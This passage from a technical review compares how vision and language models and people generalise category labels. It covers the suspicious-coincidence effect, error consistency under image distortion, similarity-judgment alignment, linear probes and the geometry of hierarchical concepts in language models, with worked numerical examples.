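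|---|---|---|
| Subordinate only | Very weak | 38% |
| Basic only | Stronger | 57% |
| Basic, then both | Stronger | 41% |
| Subordinate, then both | Stronger | 57% |

All four networks extended a new word to other members of the basic-level category to some degree, even the one that had never learned a basic-level label. That network's bias toward the basic level came only from the resemblance between pictures. The other three matched people's answers more closely and, like people, generalised less to the basic level after three subordinate examples.

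The n in the exponent makes the rule stricter with each example, much as the size principle does, whatever labels the network has learned. The networks therefore did not learn to narrow a word in this way. Without the n, Peterson and colleagues still found a basic-level bias, but after three subordinate examples the networks generalised to the basic level more than people did. The experiment tests whether a network's embeddings can support human-like answers when researchers supply the right rule for using them.

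The rule also does not adjust for the scale of each network's embeddings, so some of the difference in basic-level bias between networks trained on different labels could reflect scale. If one network places all the pictures twice as far apart as another, the poodle's score after one example is 0.37 instead of 0.61, although the pictures have the same relative positions. The researchers' plots are separate evidence that labels matter, because the network with only subordinate labels split dogs into several clusters, while the other three grouped them together.

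The last column of the table shows how well the similarities inside each network between pairs of pictures, from a set of 120, predict people's similarity ratings of the same pairs. The network trained first on basic-level labels had a strong basic-level bias but matched these ratings little better than the subordinate-only network. A network can therefore extend words more as people do without matching their similarity judgements much better. It is also uncertain whether basic-level labels improve the match, because Peterson and colleagues note that earlier work reached a similar match with a different network trained only on subordinate labels.

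### Numbers and cities in language models

Researchers can ask a language model directly whether a new item belongs with some examples, without needing a separate rule to interpret its embeddings. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested five models this way, using a game devised by Tenenbaum. A computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges whether it would also produce another number. The numbers 2, 16 and 4 could come from a program that produces even numbers, but people tend to prefer the narrower rule "powers of two". The range contains 50 even numbers and seven powers of two. If both rules start out equally probable, the narrower one is about 7 times as probable as the broader one after the first number and about 364 times as probable after all three.

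The researchers used 146 sets of numbers from an existing experiment with 606 people. They also made a version with 500 well-known cities, where the rules included "cities in Europe" and "capital cities", but collected no human answers for it. For each of the 181 city sets, they checked which possible rule best matched a model's yes and no answers. If a model is sensitive to suspicious coincidences, it should follow the narrowest rule more closely as the number of examples grows.

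Each model received three types of prompt. The plain prompt only described the game. The chain-of-thought prompt added worked examples in which the answer named a property the items shared, such as being divisible by 3. The knowledge prompt listed the relevant properties of every example and of the new item before asking the question.

With the plain prompt, the models showed little or no sensitivity. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples, but most models did no better than random answers. GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly about properties of numbers, so lack of knowledge can't explain its result. With the knowledge prompt, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's in the number game. Chain-of-thought prompts had a similar effect on GPT-4o, but the smaller models gave mixed results with both prompts.

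The share of "yes" answers in the number game is a rough measure of how widely people and models extended the rule. People said yes 24% of the time and a Bayesian model 12%.

| Model | Plain | Chain of thought | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the models mostly answered yes to the plain prompt. For numbers, however, only two of the five models did so, and GPT-3.5 almost always answered no. Some models therefore overextended the rule and at least one underextended it. Both mistakes lower the match with the narrowest rule.

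The researchers conclude that language models can show the effect when they have access to the possible rules. But the knowledge prompt may also make the task easier by letting a model compare lists of properties and answer no whenever the new item lacks something the examples share. A model that did this would favour narrow rules without reasoning about how the program chose its examples.

Larger sets can also rule out some possible meanings, whereas three Dalmatians fit every meaning that one Dalmatian does. The number 96 alone might come from a rule about multiples of 12, but 96, 90, 6 and 42 together could not. So an increase in narrow answers could come partly from having fewer rules to choose from. A stricter test would add only examples that fit every rule still possible after the first example. It would also need to use objects that have a basic level, which the numbers and cities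 in this study do not.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the weak results with the plain prompt may not hold for newer models, many of which work through a problem before answering.

### How much image distance explains

People might extend a word simply to things that look like its examples. Vera also tested this idea in the preprint comparing artificial learners with adults, by relating adults' choices in Lewis and Frank's experiments to ten measures of visual distance. Each measure gave the distance between a test picture and the average of the examples the person had just seen. Eight of the measures came from trained image encoders, one from a network with random weights, and one from the raw pixels. The data cover 520 people, some of whom took part more than once, and 172,800 decisions about whether to choose a picture.

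Within the category the examples came from, people were less likely to choose pictures that were more distant from the examples. This held for all eight trained encoders, even after Vera controlled for the picture's taxonomic level and the type of examples. For DINOv2-small, the study's main encoder, the odds of choosing a picture fell to about a twenty-fourth with each increase of one standard deviation in distance. For the untrained network, they fell to about a third, a stronger association than two of the trained encoders showed. Distance in raw pixels showed no such association. A network's structure can therefore capture some of the similarity that matters to people before any training.

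The experiment used only 24 test pictures, so the estimates for individual encoders are less certain than you would expect from the number of decisions. In a later check, Vera allowed the effect of distance to vary from picture to picture. Seven of the eight trained encoders still had a negative average effect, but the range of plausible values excluded zero for only five, and DINOv2-small was not one of them.

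Distance also does not explain how the choice of examples changes people's answers. The table shows how often adults chose superordinate matches, such as a horse after examples of dogs, and the distance in DINOv2-small between these pictures and the examples.

| Examples | Superordinate matches chosen | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| One subordinate | 2.6% | 0.880 |
| Three subordinate | 1.1% | 0.892 |
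| Three basic-level | 1.8% | 0.861 |
| Three superordinate | 77.5% | 0.845 |

The pictures were only slightly closer to the examples after three superordinate examples than after three subordinate ones. By the main estimate for DINOv2-small, that difference would raise the rate from 1.1% to about 1.8%, but the actual rate rose to 77.5%. The difference in rates also remained when distance was measured to the nearest example or averaged over all three.

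A learner could produce this large contrast without the size principle, just by eliminating meanings that don't fit the examples. Three different animals rule out "dog", so such a learner would also extend the word to a horse. The contrast shows that people do more than measure distance from the average example, but the suspicious coincidence effect is the smaller change between one subordinate example and three.

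The same embeddings might explain more of the contrast if a learner accepted a wider range of pictures when its examples were more spread out, as three different animals are compared with three Dalmatians. The acceptance rule in Vera's artificial learners already works roughly like this, because varied examples lower its threshold. With the encoder trained on ImageNet labels, the learner accepted none of the 12 superordinate matches after three subordinate examples and 10 after three superordinate ones, which is close to the adults' 1.1% and 77.5%. But it was too lenient after three basic-level examples, accepting 3 of the 12 where adults accepted 1.8%.

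By contrast, no trained encoder reproduced the adults' increase when a single distance threshold was used for both subordinate and superordinate examples. The best one produced a gain of 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for adults, a difference of only about one picture in 12. These comparisons were also post hoc, and Vera did not fit the human data with a model that accounts for the spread of the examples. The results are therefore evidence against the study's distance measures, which all used each encoder's final embedding, but they don't rule out visual similarity in general as an explanation of how adults extend words.

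Vera also tested whether the order of trials, which mattered a lot in Lewis and Frank's experiments, changes how strongly distance affects people's choices. A first analysis, which treated all 172,800 decisions as independent evidence, suggested that it does. But order varied only between the 12 experiments, and when Vera compared the experiments, the result was inconclusive.

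## Whether networks and people make the same errors

A network and people can have the same overextension and underextension rates but make errors on different pictures. The network might miss dogs in snow, for example, while people miss dogs in poor light. Researchers can compare a network with people on overall accuracy, on which pictures they get wrong, and on which wrong answers they give. A network can match people on one of these measures but not on the others.

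### Errors on the same pictures

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same pictures right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, the measure that Hollink and colleagues used to compare their two annotators. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

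where the observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose a person and a network each label 200 pictures and each get 80% right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. Each makes 40 errors, and they are both wrong on 15 of the same pictures, compared with 8 expected by chance.

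A κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, which is possible only if their accuracies are equal. If a network gets 95% right and a person gets 75%, they must disagree on at least 20% of the pictures, and κ cannot exceed 0.27. A low κ may therefore mean only that one observer is much more accurate than the other.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency (κ) does not depend on which wrong label an observer gives. If a person mistakes a blurred husky for a wolf and a network mistakes it for a truck, κ counts this as agreement because both were wrong. It therefore cannot show whether a network confuses dogs with similar animals, as people do, or with unrelated things.

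*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure called misclassification agreement, which applies the same formula to the labels, using only the pictures that both observers got wrong. Suppose the person and the network gave the same wrong label to 9 of their 15 shared errors, or 60%. If both spread their wrong answers evenly over the same five labels, they would match 20% of the time by chance. The score is then (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.5.

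This score uses only 15 of the 200 pictures, so it is less certain than κ. It also treats all mismatches alike. If the person answers "wolf", a network output of "fox" lowers the score as much as "truck" does, although "fox" is much closer to the human mistake.

### ImageNet classifiers in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 labels into the same categories, so a network that mistook a beagle for a Dalmatian was still marked correct, because both are dogs. Most of the errors in this experiment are therefore mistakes at about the basic level.

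In the largest test, ten people and all the networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. It was 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its makers called the best current model of object recognition in the primate brain, and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012.

The networks agreed with one another far more than people agreed with one another, with a κ of 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks use similar strategies. But κ between networks would also be higher because they all trained on ImageNet and because an ordinary network always gives the same answer to the same picture, whereas people have lapses.

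The result also depended on the type of picture. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors on black silhouettes, but ImageNet accuracy made no difference on line drawings or the shape-texture pictures. People averaged 75% accuracy on silhouettes and the networks 54%, and two observers with those accuracies can have a κ of at most about 0.56.

In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) concluded that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They also argued against ranking models by a single score, because a model can predict people's average accuracy well but their errors on individual pictures badly.

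### LAION-C

Early tests used blurred or noisy pictures because ImageNet classifiers had not trained on them. Such pictures are common on the web, so newer models have probably trained on many of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with geometric shapes. The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. They tested 58 vision models on these pictures, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of them. Nineteen people also classified 600 pictures each.

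GPT-4o's average accuracy of 54.1% was close to the best human observer's 55.2%, but their scores differed widely on some kinds of picture. GPT-4o scored 80.1% against 63.4% on pictures with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, and 42.8% against 58.0% on mosaics. The best vision model averaged 67.5%, well above any person. Li and colleagues suspect that when stickers hid nearly all of the object, some models used the background still visible.

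The κ between the vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the caption of the paper's plot, though the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That conclusion is hard to judge from these numbers. Every person saw different pictures, so κ between people can't be calculated, and 0.45 might be close to human agreement or far below it.

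The researchers also seem to have calculated κ over all distortions and strengths together, which can by itself make κ positive. Suppose a person and a network both get 95% right on an easy half of the pictures and 25% right on a hard half, and that their errors within each half are unrelated. Within each half, κ is zero. Over the whole set, both are right 60% of the time, so they would be expected to agree on 52% of the pictures by chance. They agree on 76.5%, which gives a κ of 0.51. In this case, κ would be this high only because heavy distortion makes recognition harder for both.

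### Mild and severe distortion

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating agreement separately for each type and strength of distortion. They used an existing collection of human answers to distorted pictures in 16 categories, with four people per condition, and compared them with 31 models. To put different distortions on one scale, they measured how far each lowered people's accuracy:

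score = (average logit for distorted pictures − average logit for undistorted ones) / (standard deviation for undistorted ones)

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. For undistorted pictures, the average logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and the standard deviation was 0.28. An accuracy of 70% has a logit of 0.85, so a distortion that lowered people's accuracy to 70% would have a score of about −4.6.

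The scores fell into four groups. In one, people did about as well as on undistorted pictures, and in another they did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues based their main comparisons on the two groups in between, which correspond to mild and severe distortion.

The comparison covered three families of model: convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another) and vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP. With mild distortion, the errors of vision-language models and convolutional networks were more like people's than those of vision transformers were. With severe distortion, the errors of vision transformers and vision-language models were about equally human-like, and those of convolutional networks were less so. On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people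 was close to zero. Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

These rankings average error consistency and misclassification agreement, then divide the result by the same average for pairs of people. The two measures often diverge, so the average hides useful detail. When contrast was severely reduced, people agreed closely on which pictures were too hard but rarely gave the same wrong answer. With one of the milder distortions, people agreed less about which pictures were hard, but two people who both failed often chose the same wrong label. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to the level of misclassification agreement found between people, but they still failed on different pictures from people.

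Xu and colleagues treat agreement between people as an upper limit for models. This is a sensible standard, but a model can mathematically exceed it. Suppose each person gets 90% right on half of the pictures and 30% right on the other half, with random errors within each half. Two people then have a κ of about 0.38. A network that always succeeds on the easier half and always fails on the harder half has a κ of 0.60 with each person, because it follows the pattern of difficulty that people share without adding random errors.

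The comparison between families is also partly a comparison of training data. The convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet, while CLIP was trained on a much larger collection of pictures and text. If that collection included blurred pictures, as Li and colleagues' search of another web collection suggests, CLIP's training covered one of the distortions in the test. People also see blur, so CLIP's advantage may be real, but it need not come from its use of language or its design.

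### Disagreement between people

People may reasonably disagree about what a picture shows, but a single correct label doesn't record that disagreement. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10H, which records how people divided their answers for each picture in a standard set of small photographs. With such data, researchers can compare a network with people even on pictures that the network gets right.

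Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Cross-entropy is one way to score how closely a network's probabilities match these shares. It is −Σ (share of people who gave the label) × ln(the network's probability for the label), and a lower score means a closer match.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread as people | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.67 |
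| Confident | 99% | 1% | 0% | 1.85 |
| Unsure between cat and truck | 60% | 1% | 39% | 2.15 |

All three networks answer "cat". If the picture does show a cat, accuracy and κ do not distinguish them, although only one of them is uncertain between cat and dog, as people are. The spread in people's answers is also hard to interpret. People may disagree about a picture because it lacks detail, because they draw the boundary between cats and dogs in different places, or because some of them answered carelessly.

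### Similarity judgments at several levels

When people and networks both recognise pictures easily, there are few errors to compare. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) instead studied which pictures seem alike. For their Levels dataset, 473 people saw three ImageNet pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Five people judged each set of three.

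Coarse-grained sets contained pictures from three different categories, class-boundary sets contained two pictures from one category and one from another, and fine-grained sets contained three pictures from the same category. These names do not correspond to the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels. A class-boundary set might contain two dogs and a chair, much like the sets that three-year-olds solved almost perfectly in 1976.

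For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and counted the remaining one as its choice. They then trained the networks to match human-like judgments and tested them again. The table shows how often each network agreed with the majority of people before and after this training; random guessing would agree 33% of the time.

| Network and original training | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
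|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35% → 69% | 41% → 60% | 94% → 94% |
| DINOv1, pictures without labels | 52% → 66% | 63% → 63% | 90% → 94% |
| CapPa, writing captions | 43% → 66% | 49% → 60% | 70% → 93% |
| SigLIP, matching pictures with text | 47% → 68% | 53% → 61% | 82% → 94% |
| One person compared with the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |

Before the extra training, most of the networks could pick out the two pictures from the same category, but they were poor at judging which two of three different categories were most alike. ViT-L scored barely above chance on coarse-grained sets. Training on 1,000 separate labels rewards a network for keeping classes apart, but not for placing lizards nearer to fish than to plants. In ViT-B, a smaller version of ViT-L, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. These results may still fit the evidence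 that networks learn broad distinctions first, because a network may learn the difference between animals and plants early and still end up with distances that do not reflect it.

Some networks already contained the missing information. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of SigLIP's embeddings to human judgments, without changing the network itself, and its coarse-grained score rose from 47% to 68%. The same procedure raised ViT-L's score only to 42%.

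### How the alignment training worked

The full method uses a large version of SigLIP as a teacher. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of the teacher's embeddings to people's odd-one-out choices for pictures of 1,854 objects. They then used the adjusted teacher to label ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and trained the other networks to reproduce its probabilities for each possible pair. A penalty on large weight changes helped preserve what the networks had already learned.

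Afterwards, pictures from the same basic-level category tended to be closer together in the networks' embeddings. Pictures from the same superordinate category also tended to be somewhat closer, while those from different superordinate categories moved apart. The networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On coarse-grained sets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

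Only part of the improvement came from human judgments. As a control, the researchers trained the networks on the judgments of the unadjusted teacher. This raised ViT-L's coarse-grained score from 35% to 58%, about two-thirds of its total gain, and produced about nine-tenths of the gain on fine-grained sets, so ViT-L improved mostly by copying a stronger network. The human judgments mattered much more for SigLIP, whose coarse-grained score rose only to 52% with the unadjusted teacher.

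The trained networks also agreed with the majority more often than individual people did on coarse-grained and class-boundary sets. A network can do this without being more human-like than people are. If 62% of people choose the most common answer to each set, people score about 62% on average, while a network that always gives that answer scores 100%. Compared with that maximum, the coarse-grained score of 68% leaves considerable room for improvement.

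Levels does not measure errors in the usual sense, because three unrelated things have no correct odd one out. The training raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. The networks made fewer errors of a kind that people avoid, but this does not show that their remaining errors resembled people's.

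### Other causes of shared errors

Some pictures are hard for any observer. A person and a network will both fail to recognise a dog that fills three pixels, whatever features they rely on, so a κ above zero is weak evidence of a shared strategy. Difficulty also affects which categories people confuse. Xu and colleagues found that people's confusions were more similar across distortions of similar difficulty than across different strengths of the same distortion. To control for difficulty, researchers could group pictures by how many people get them right and calculate κ within each group, which requires many answers per picture.

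Wrong labels in the answer key can also create agreement. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and a person and a network each misidentify 10% of the correctly labelled pictures, with unrelated errors. If both correctly identify the mislabelled pictures, both answers count as wrong. This alone gives a κ of 0.31, nearly the value that Geirhos and colleagues found between people. It also raises misclassification agreement, because both observers give the same "wrong" label. The effect on κ is much smaller when real errors are common. If both observers get only 60% of the correctly labelled pictures right, the same 5% of wrong labels gives a κ of 0.07.

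Li and colleagues checked their pictures by hand to remove ambiguous ones, but an answer key also depends on how researchers define the categories. Their instructions to GPT-4o and Gemini list whales under "fish" and lions under "cat". Under these definitions, "fish" is the correct answer for a whale, so a model that gives it is scored as correct and a person who rejects it is scored as wrong.

Training data can produce human-like errors more directly. If people often write "dog" under pictures of wolves, a vision-language model can learn to copy that error even if it can easily distinguish wolves from dogs. Training a second copy of the model on the same pictures with corrected captions would test whether the captions caused the error.

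The existing results support only the claim that some pictures are hard for both networks and people, and that the two share some confusions, though people usually share more with one another. They provide little evidence about overextension, because most of the pictures come from clearly separate categories and every observer must choose from a fixed list. Researchers could test overextension more directly by having people and networks answer "Is this a dog?" for undistorted pictures of dogs, wolves and foxes. With many human answers per picture, they could calculate κ separately for dogs and for other animals. A network that overextends "dog" as people do should classify the same wolves and foxes as dogs.

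## Category directions, probes and interventions inside networks

A network could mistake foxes for dogs in the same cases as people do without having an internal representation of dogs in general. It might have a separate rule for each breed. To show that a network has an internal category and uses it, researchers need evidence that a probe detects the category in the network rather than learning the categorisation itself, that the signal extends to atypical members, and that changing the signal changes the network's output as predicted.

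### What a probe can show

A linear probe gives each embedding h a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, b is a number, and w·h is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the probe is for birds, a positive score means "bird". The vector w is the category's direction in the embedding space, because moving an embedding along it raises the score fastest.

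High accuracy on the training examples means little, because a linear probe with 2,048 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 points. Testing on new examples helps, but if sentences about Dalmatians appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn that Dalmatians are animals as an isolated fact. One control is to train a second probe on random labels, one for each kind. If the real probe gets 95% of new sentences right and the random one gets 90%, most of the real probe's success could come from memorising kinds, which would be unlikely if the random one got only 55%. A stricter test uses only kinds that were left out of training.

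Even then, the probe may detect a different property that usually accompanies the category. Suppose researchers train a probe for "bird" on robins, sparrows, salmon and dogs. A probe that detects flight would classify all of these examples correctly, and most new birds too.

| Property detected | Robin | Penguin | Bat | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a bird | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flying | Yes | No | Yes | No |

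Testing a probe on penguins and bats can show whether it detects birds or only resemblance to a typical bird. The test needs similar non-members, such as bats, as well as atypical members, such as penguins, because a probe that accepted every animal would also accept the penguin.

A probe that passes all these tests shows that the category can be read from the network's activations, but the network may not use that information. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, both high for birds and low for everything else, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe could read the category perfectly from the second number, yet changing that number would not affect the output.

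### A geometry for nested categories

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a category direction by its effect on the model's output. In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of its embedding of the text so far with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the word. Adding the vector for "animal" to the text's embedding should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between one animal and another.

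Adding the animal vector must not favour "dog" over "cat", which it would do if its dot product with "dog" were larger. It must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word is zero. Park and colleagues prove that, if such vectors exist, the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's is at right angles to the parent's vector.

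In a two-dimensional example, dog words are at (1, 1), bird words are at (1, −1) and "truck" is at (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (1, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "dog" leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure for a breed, with "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and a vector for what makes a dog a corgi.

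Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for one dog word, one bird word and "truck".

| Added to the text's embedding | Dog | Bird | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Twice the animal vector, (2, 0) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Twice the step from animal to dog, (0, 2) | 87% | 2% | 12% |

Adding the animal vector leaves the odds between dog and bird unchanged, as the definition requires. But the step towards "dog" also raises the total probability of the animals from 67% to 88%.

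The exact theory does not allow for typicality, because "penguin" would have the same dot product with the bird vector as "robin". If "penguin" had a smaller dot product, steering the model towards birds would also steer it towards typical birds. Park and colleagues expect real models to meet the condition only approximately, with the values for individual words scattered around the predicted one. Comparing this scatter with human typicality ratings would show whether it is just noise.

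### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues estimated such vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, mainly in Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They used 70% of the words in each category to find its vector and tested it on the rest. Under the theory, members of a category should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored about 0.

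They also calculated the effect of adding the vector for a broad contrast to the text's embedding. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log odds between pairs of words.

| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
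| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

In the first row, the odds of an animal word over a plant word rise about 170-fold on average, while the average odds of a reptile word over a mammal word hardly change. The vector still raises the odds for some reptile-mammal pairs and lowers them for others, since the standard deviation of 1.22 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in the odds.

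This intervention also adds little to the evidence from reading the vectors. In the last layer, the change in the log odds between two words is the difference between their dot products with the added vector, whatever the text. Adding any direction that separates animal words from plant words there must therefore shift the output towards animals. Information can be readable but unused only in earlier layers, where later computation may not use a direction, and Park and colleagues' method does not apply to those layers.

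### Does the right angle reflect meaning?

Park and colleagues found that the cosine between the parent vector and the step to its child was close to 0, meaning that the two are nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts. However, two random vectors with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the result is trivial. They report similar geometry for categories made of unrelated words and, in the longer version of their critique, even for the word vectors of an untrained model.

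One of their examples, a plot in the earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, is weaker. The vectors for joy and sadness seem to be at right angles in the plot, although the emotions are opposites. In a reply to the post, one of Park's co-authors pointed out that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from a right angle.

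Park and colleagues later added controls. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this would happen even if the real parents' vectors carried no meaning. If the vectors for a child c and a random parent r are unrelated and equally long, c·r is about 0, so the cosine between c − r and r is about −1/√2, or −0.71.

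The shuffled control is more informative, but it can also produce right angles. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If a parent has 100 words and its child has 50 of them, the parent's squared length is 1/100, and its dot product with the child is also 1/100. The step from parent to child is therefore at right angles to the parent, although the word vectors have nothing in common. Park and colleagues found the same effect when they shuffled the real vectors, and attribute it to the child's words being a subset of the parent's.

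To break this link, they estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words. The real vectors stayed at right angles, but the shuffled ones had cosines of about −0.2. The simple model of averages gives similar values, −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 when it has a quarter. The real vectors probably stay at right angles because animal words share a component that almost any sample of them will pick up.

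The test is therefore good evidence that the words in a category share a component in the model, but weaker evidence that the model uses right angles to encode a hierarchy. Whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals would probably be nearly at right angles to the shared component anyway. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) imposes the same geometry on a classifier's category vectors, so its presence there isn't evidence that networks learn it by themselves.

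*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proposes that the geometry comes from how often words appear near each other in text. Words that are closer in WordNet tend to do so more often. Nava and Wyart modelled this association as falling exponentially with WordNet distance, and in their fitted example each further step reduced it to about 29% of its previous value. In vectors built from this rule alone, the step from parent to child was also nearly right-angled, but it was not when parents were randomly reassigned. On this account, the geometry reflects meaning, because related words occur together, but the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to produce it.

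### Neurons that several concepts share

Researchers can also look for categories in individual neurons, the units whose activations make up a layer's output. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) used the "finding experts" method of Suau and colleagues (2023), which treats each neuron as a simple probe. For a concept such as "cat", they generated 400 sentences about cats and took 1,000 sentences about other things. They used average precision to score how well each neuron's activation separated the two sets. A perfect neuron scores 1, and a neuron unrelated to cats scores about 0.29, the share of cat sentences. Any neuron that scored above a threshold, usually 0.5, counted as an expert on cats.

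The researchers applied this to three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They measured the similarity of two concepts by the overlap between their sets of experts and compared it with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest, compared with 0.84 between people. For embeddings of single words, it was 0.25. This comparison favours the neurons, because each set of experts came from hundreds of sentences and each embedding from one isolated word. Averaging embeddings over the same sentences would make the comparison fairer.

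To look for a hierarchy, Fedzechkina and colleagues chose ten broad categories with four members each, such as "animal" with dog, cat, horse and cheetah. They found the neurons that were experts on all four members and calculated what share were also experts on the broad concept. For comparison, one baseline paired each broad concept with four random concepts, and the other paired it with the four members of a random category, such as "animal" with four items of clothing. The table shows some results for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

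| Broad concept | Real members | Four random concepts | Members of a random category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 42% | 1% | 8% |
| Furniture | 70% | 9% | 5% |
| Vehicle | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| Occupation | 32% | 3% | 6% |

The real categories scored far above both baselines, so the overlap depends on which concepts belong together. Some of the overlap could still come from the text, because sentences about dogs and horses often contain the word "animal", and a neuron that responds to that word would count as an expert on all three concepts. Removing such sentences would test this. All four animals are mammals, so some of the 58% of shared neurons that were not experts on "animal" may respond to mammals or to four-legged things. Adding a robin and a salmon would help test that possibility.

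The hierarchy became stable around step 4,000 of 143,000, about 3% of the way through training. The researchers examined only seven checkpoints, with none between steps 1,000 and 4,000 or between 4,000 and 36,000, so the timing is approximate. The sets of experts overlapped little from one checkpoint to the next before step 36,000. The relations between concepts therefore seem to have settled while many of the neurons behind them were still changing. These results don't show which level came first, because the measure requires both a broad concept and its members.

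In the 1976 experiments' terms, most of these broad concepts are superordinate and their members are basic-level, so breeds and other subordinate kinds are missing. "Dog" and "cat" shared more experts with each other than either did with "animal". That fits the finding that basic-level categories within a superordinate are similar to one another, but it doesn't show that the basic level has a special status.

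Suau and colleagues developed the method to steer the text a model produces, but Fedzechkina and colleagues did not change the activity of the expert neurons. A steered model's text depends on how many neurons researchers activate, and Fedzechkina and colleagues had no clear basis for choosing a number. Their results therefore concern the information that can be read from the neurons' activity.

### When readable categories are not used

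Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether information about hierarchies can be read from the earlier layers of four language models and whether the models use it. Their data included places, people, organisations, research topics and organisms. For each domain and each depth in the hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the model's representation of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that things in Japan should share. To make memorisation harder, they fitted the maps on some branches of the hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

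They measured reading by how often the representation had its largest dot product with the correct parent's direction. To measure use, they subtracted that direction from the representation and added another parent's. With "Paris is part of", for example, they might subtract the France direction and add the Germany direction. The intervention succeeded if "Germany" then became more probable than "France".

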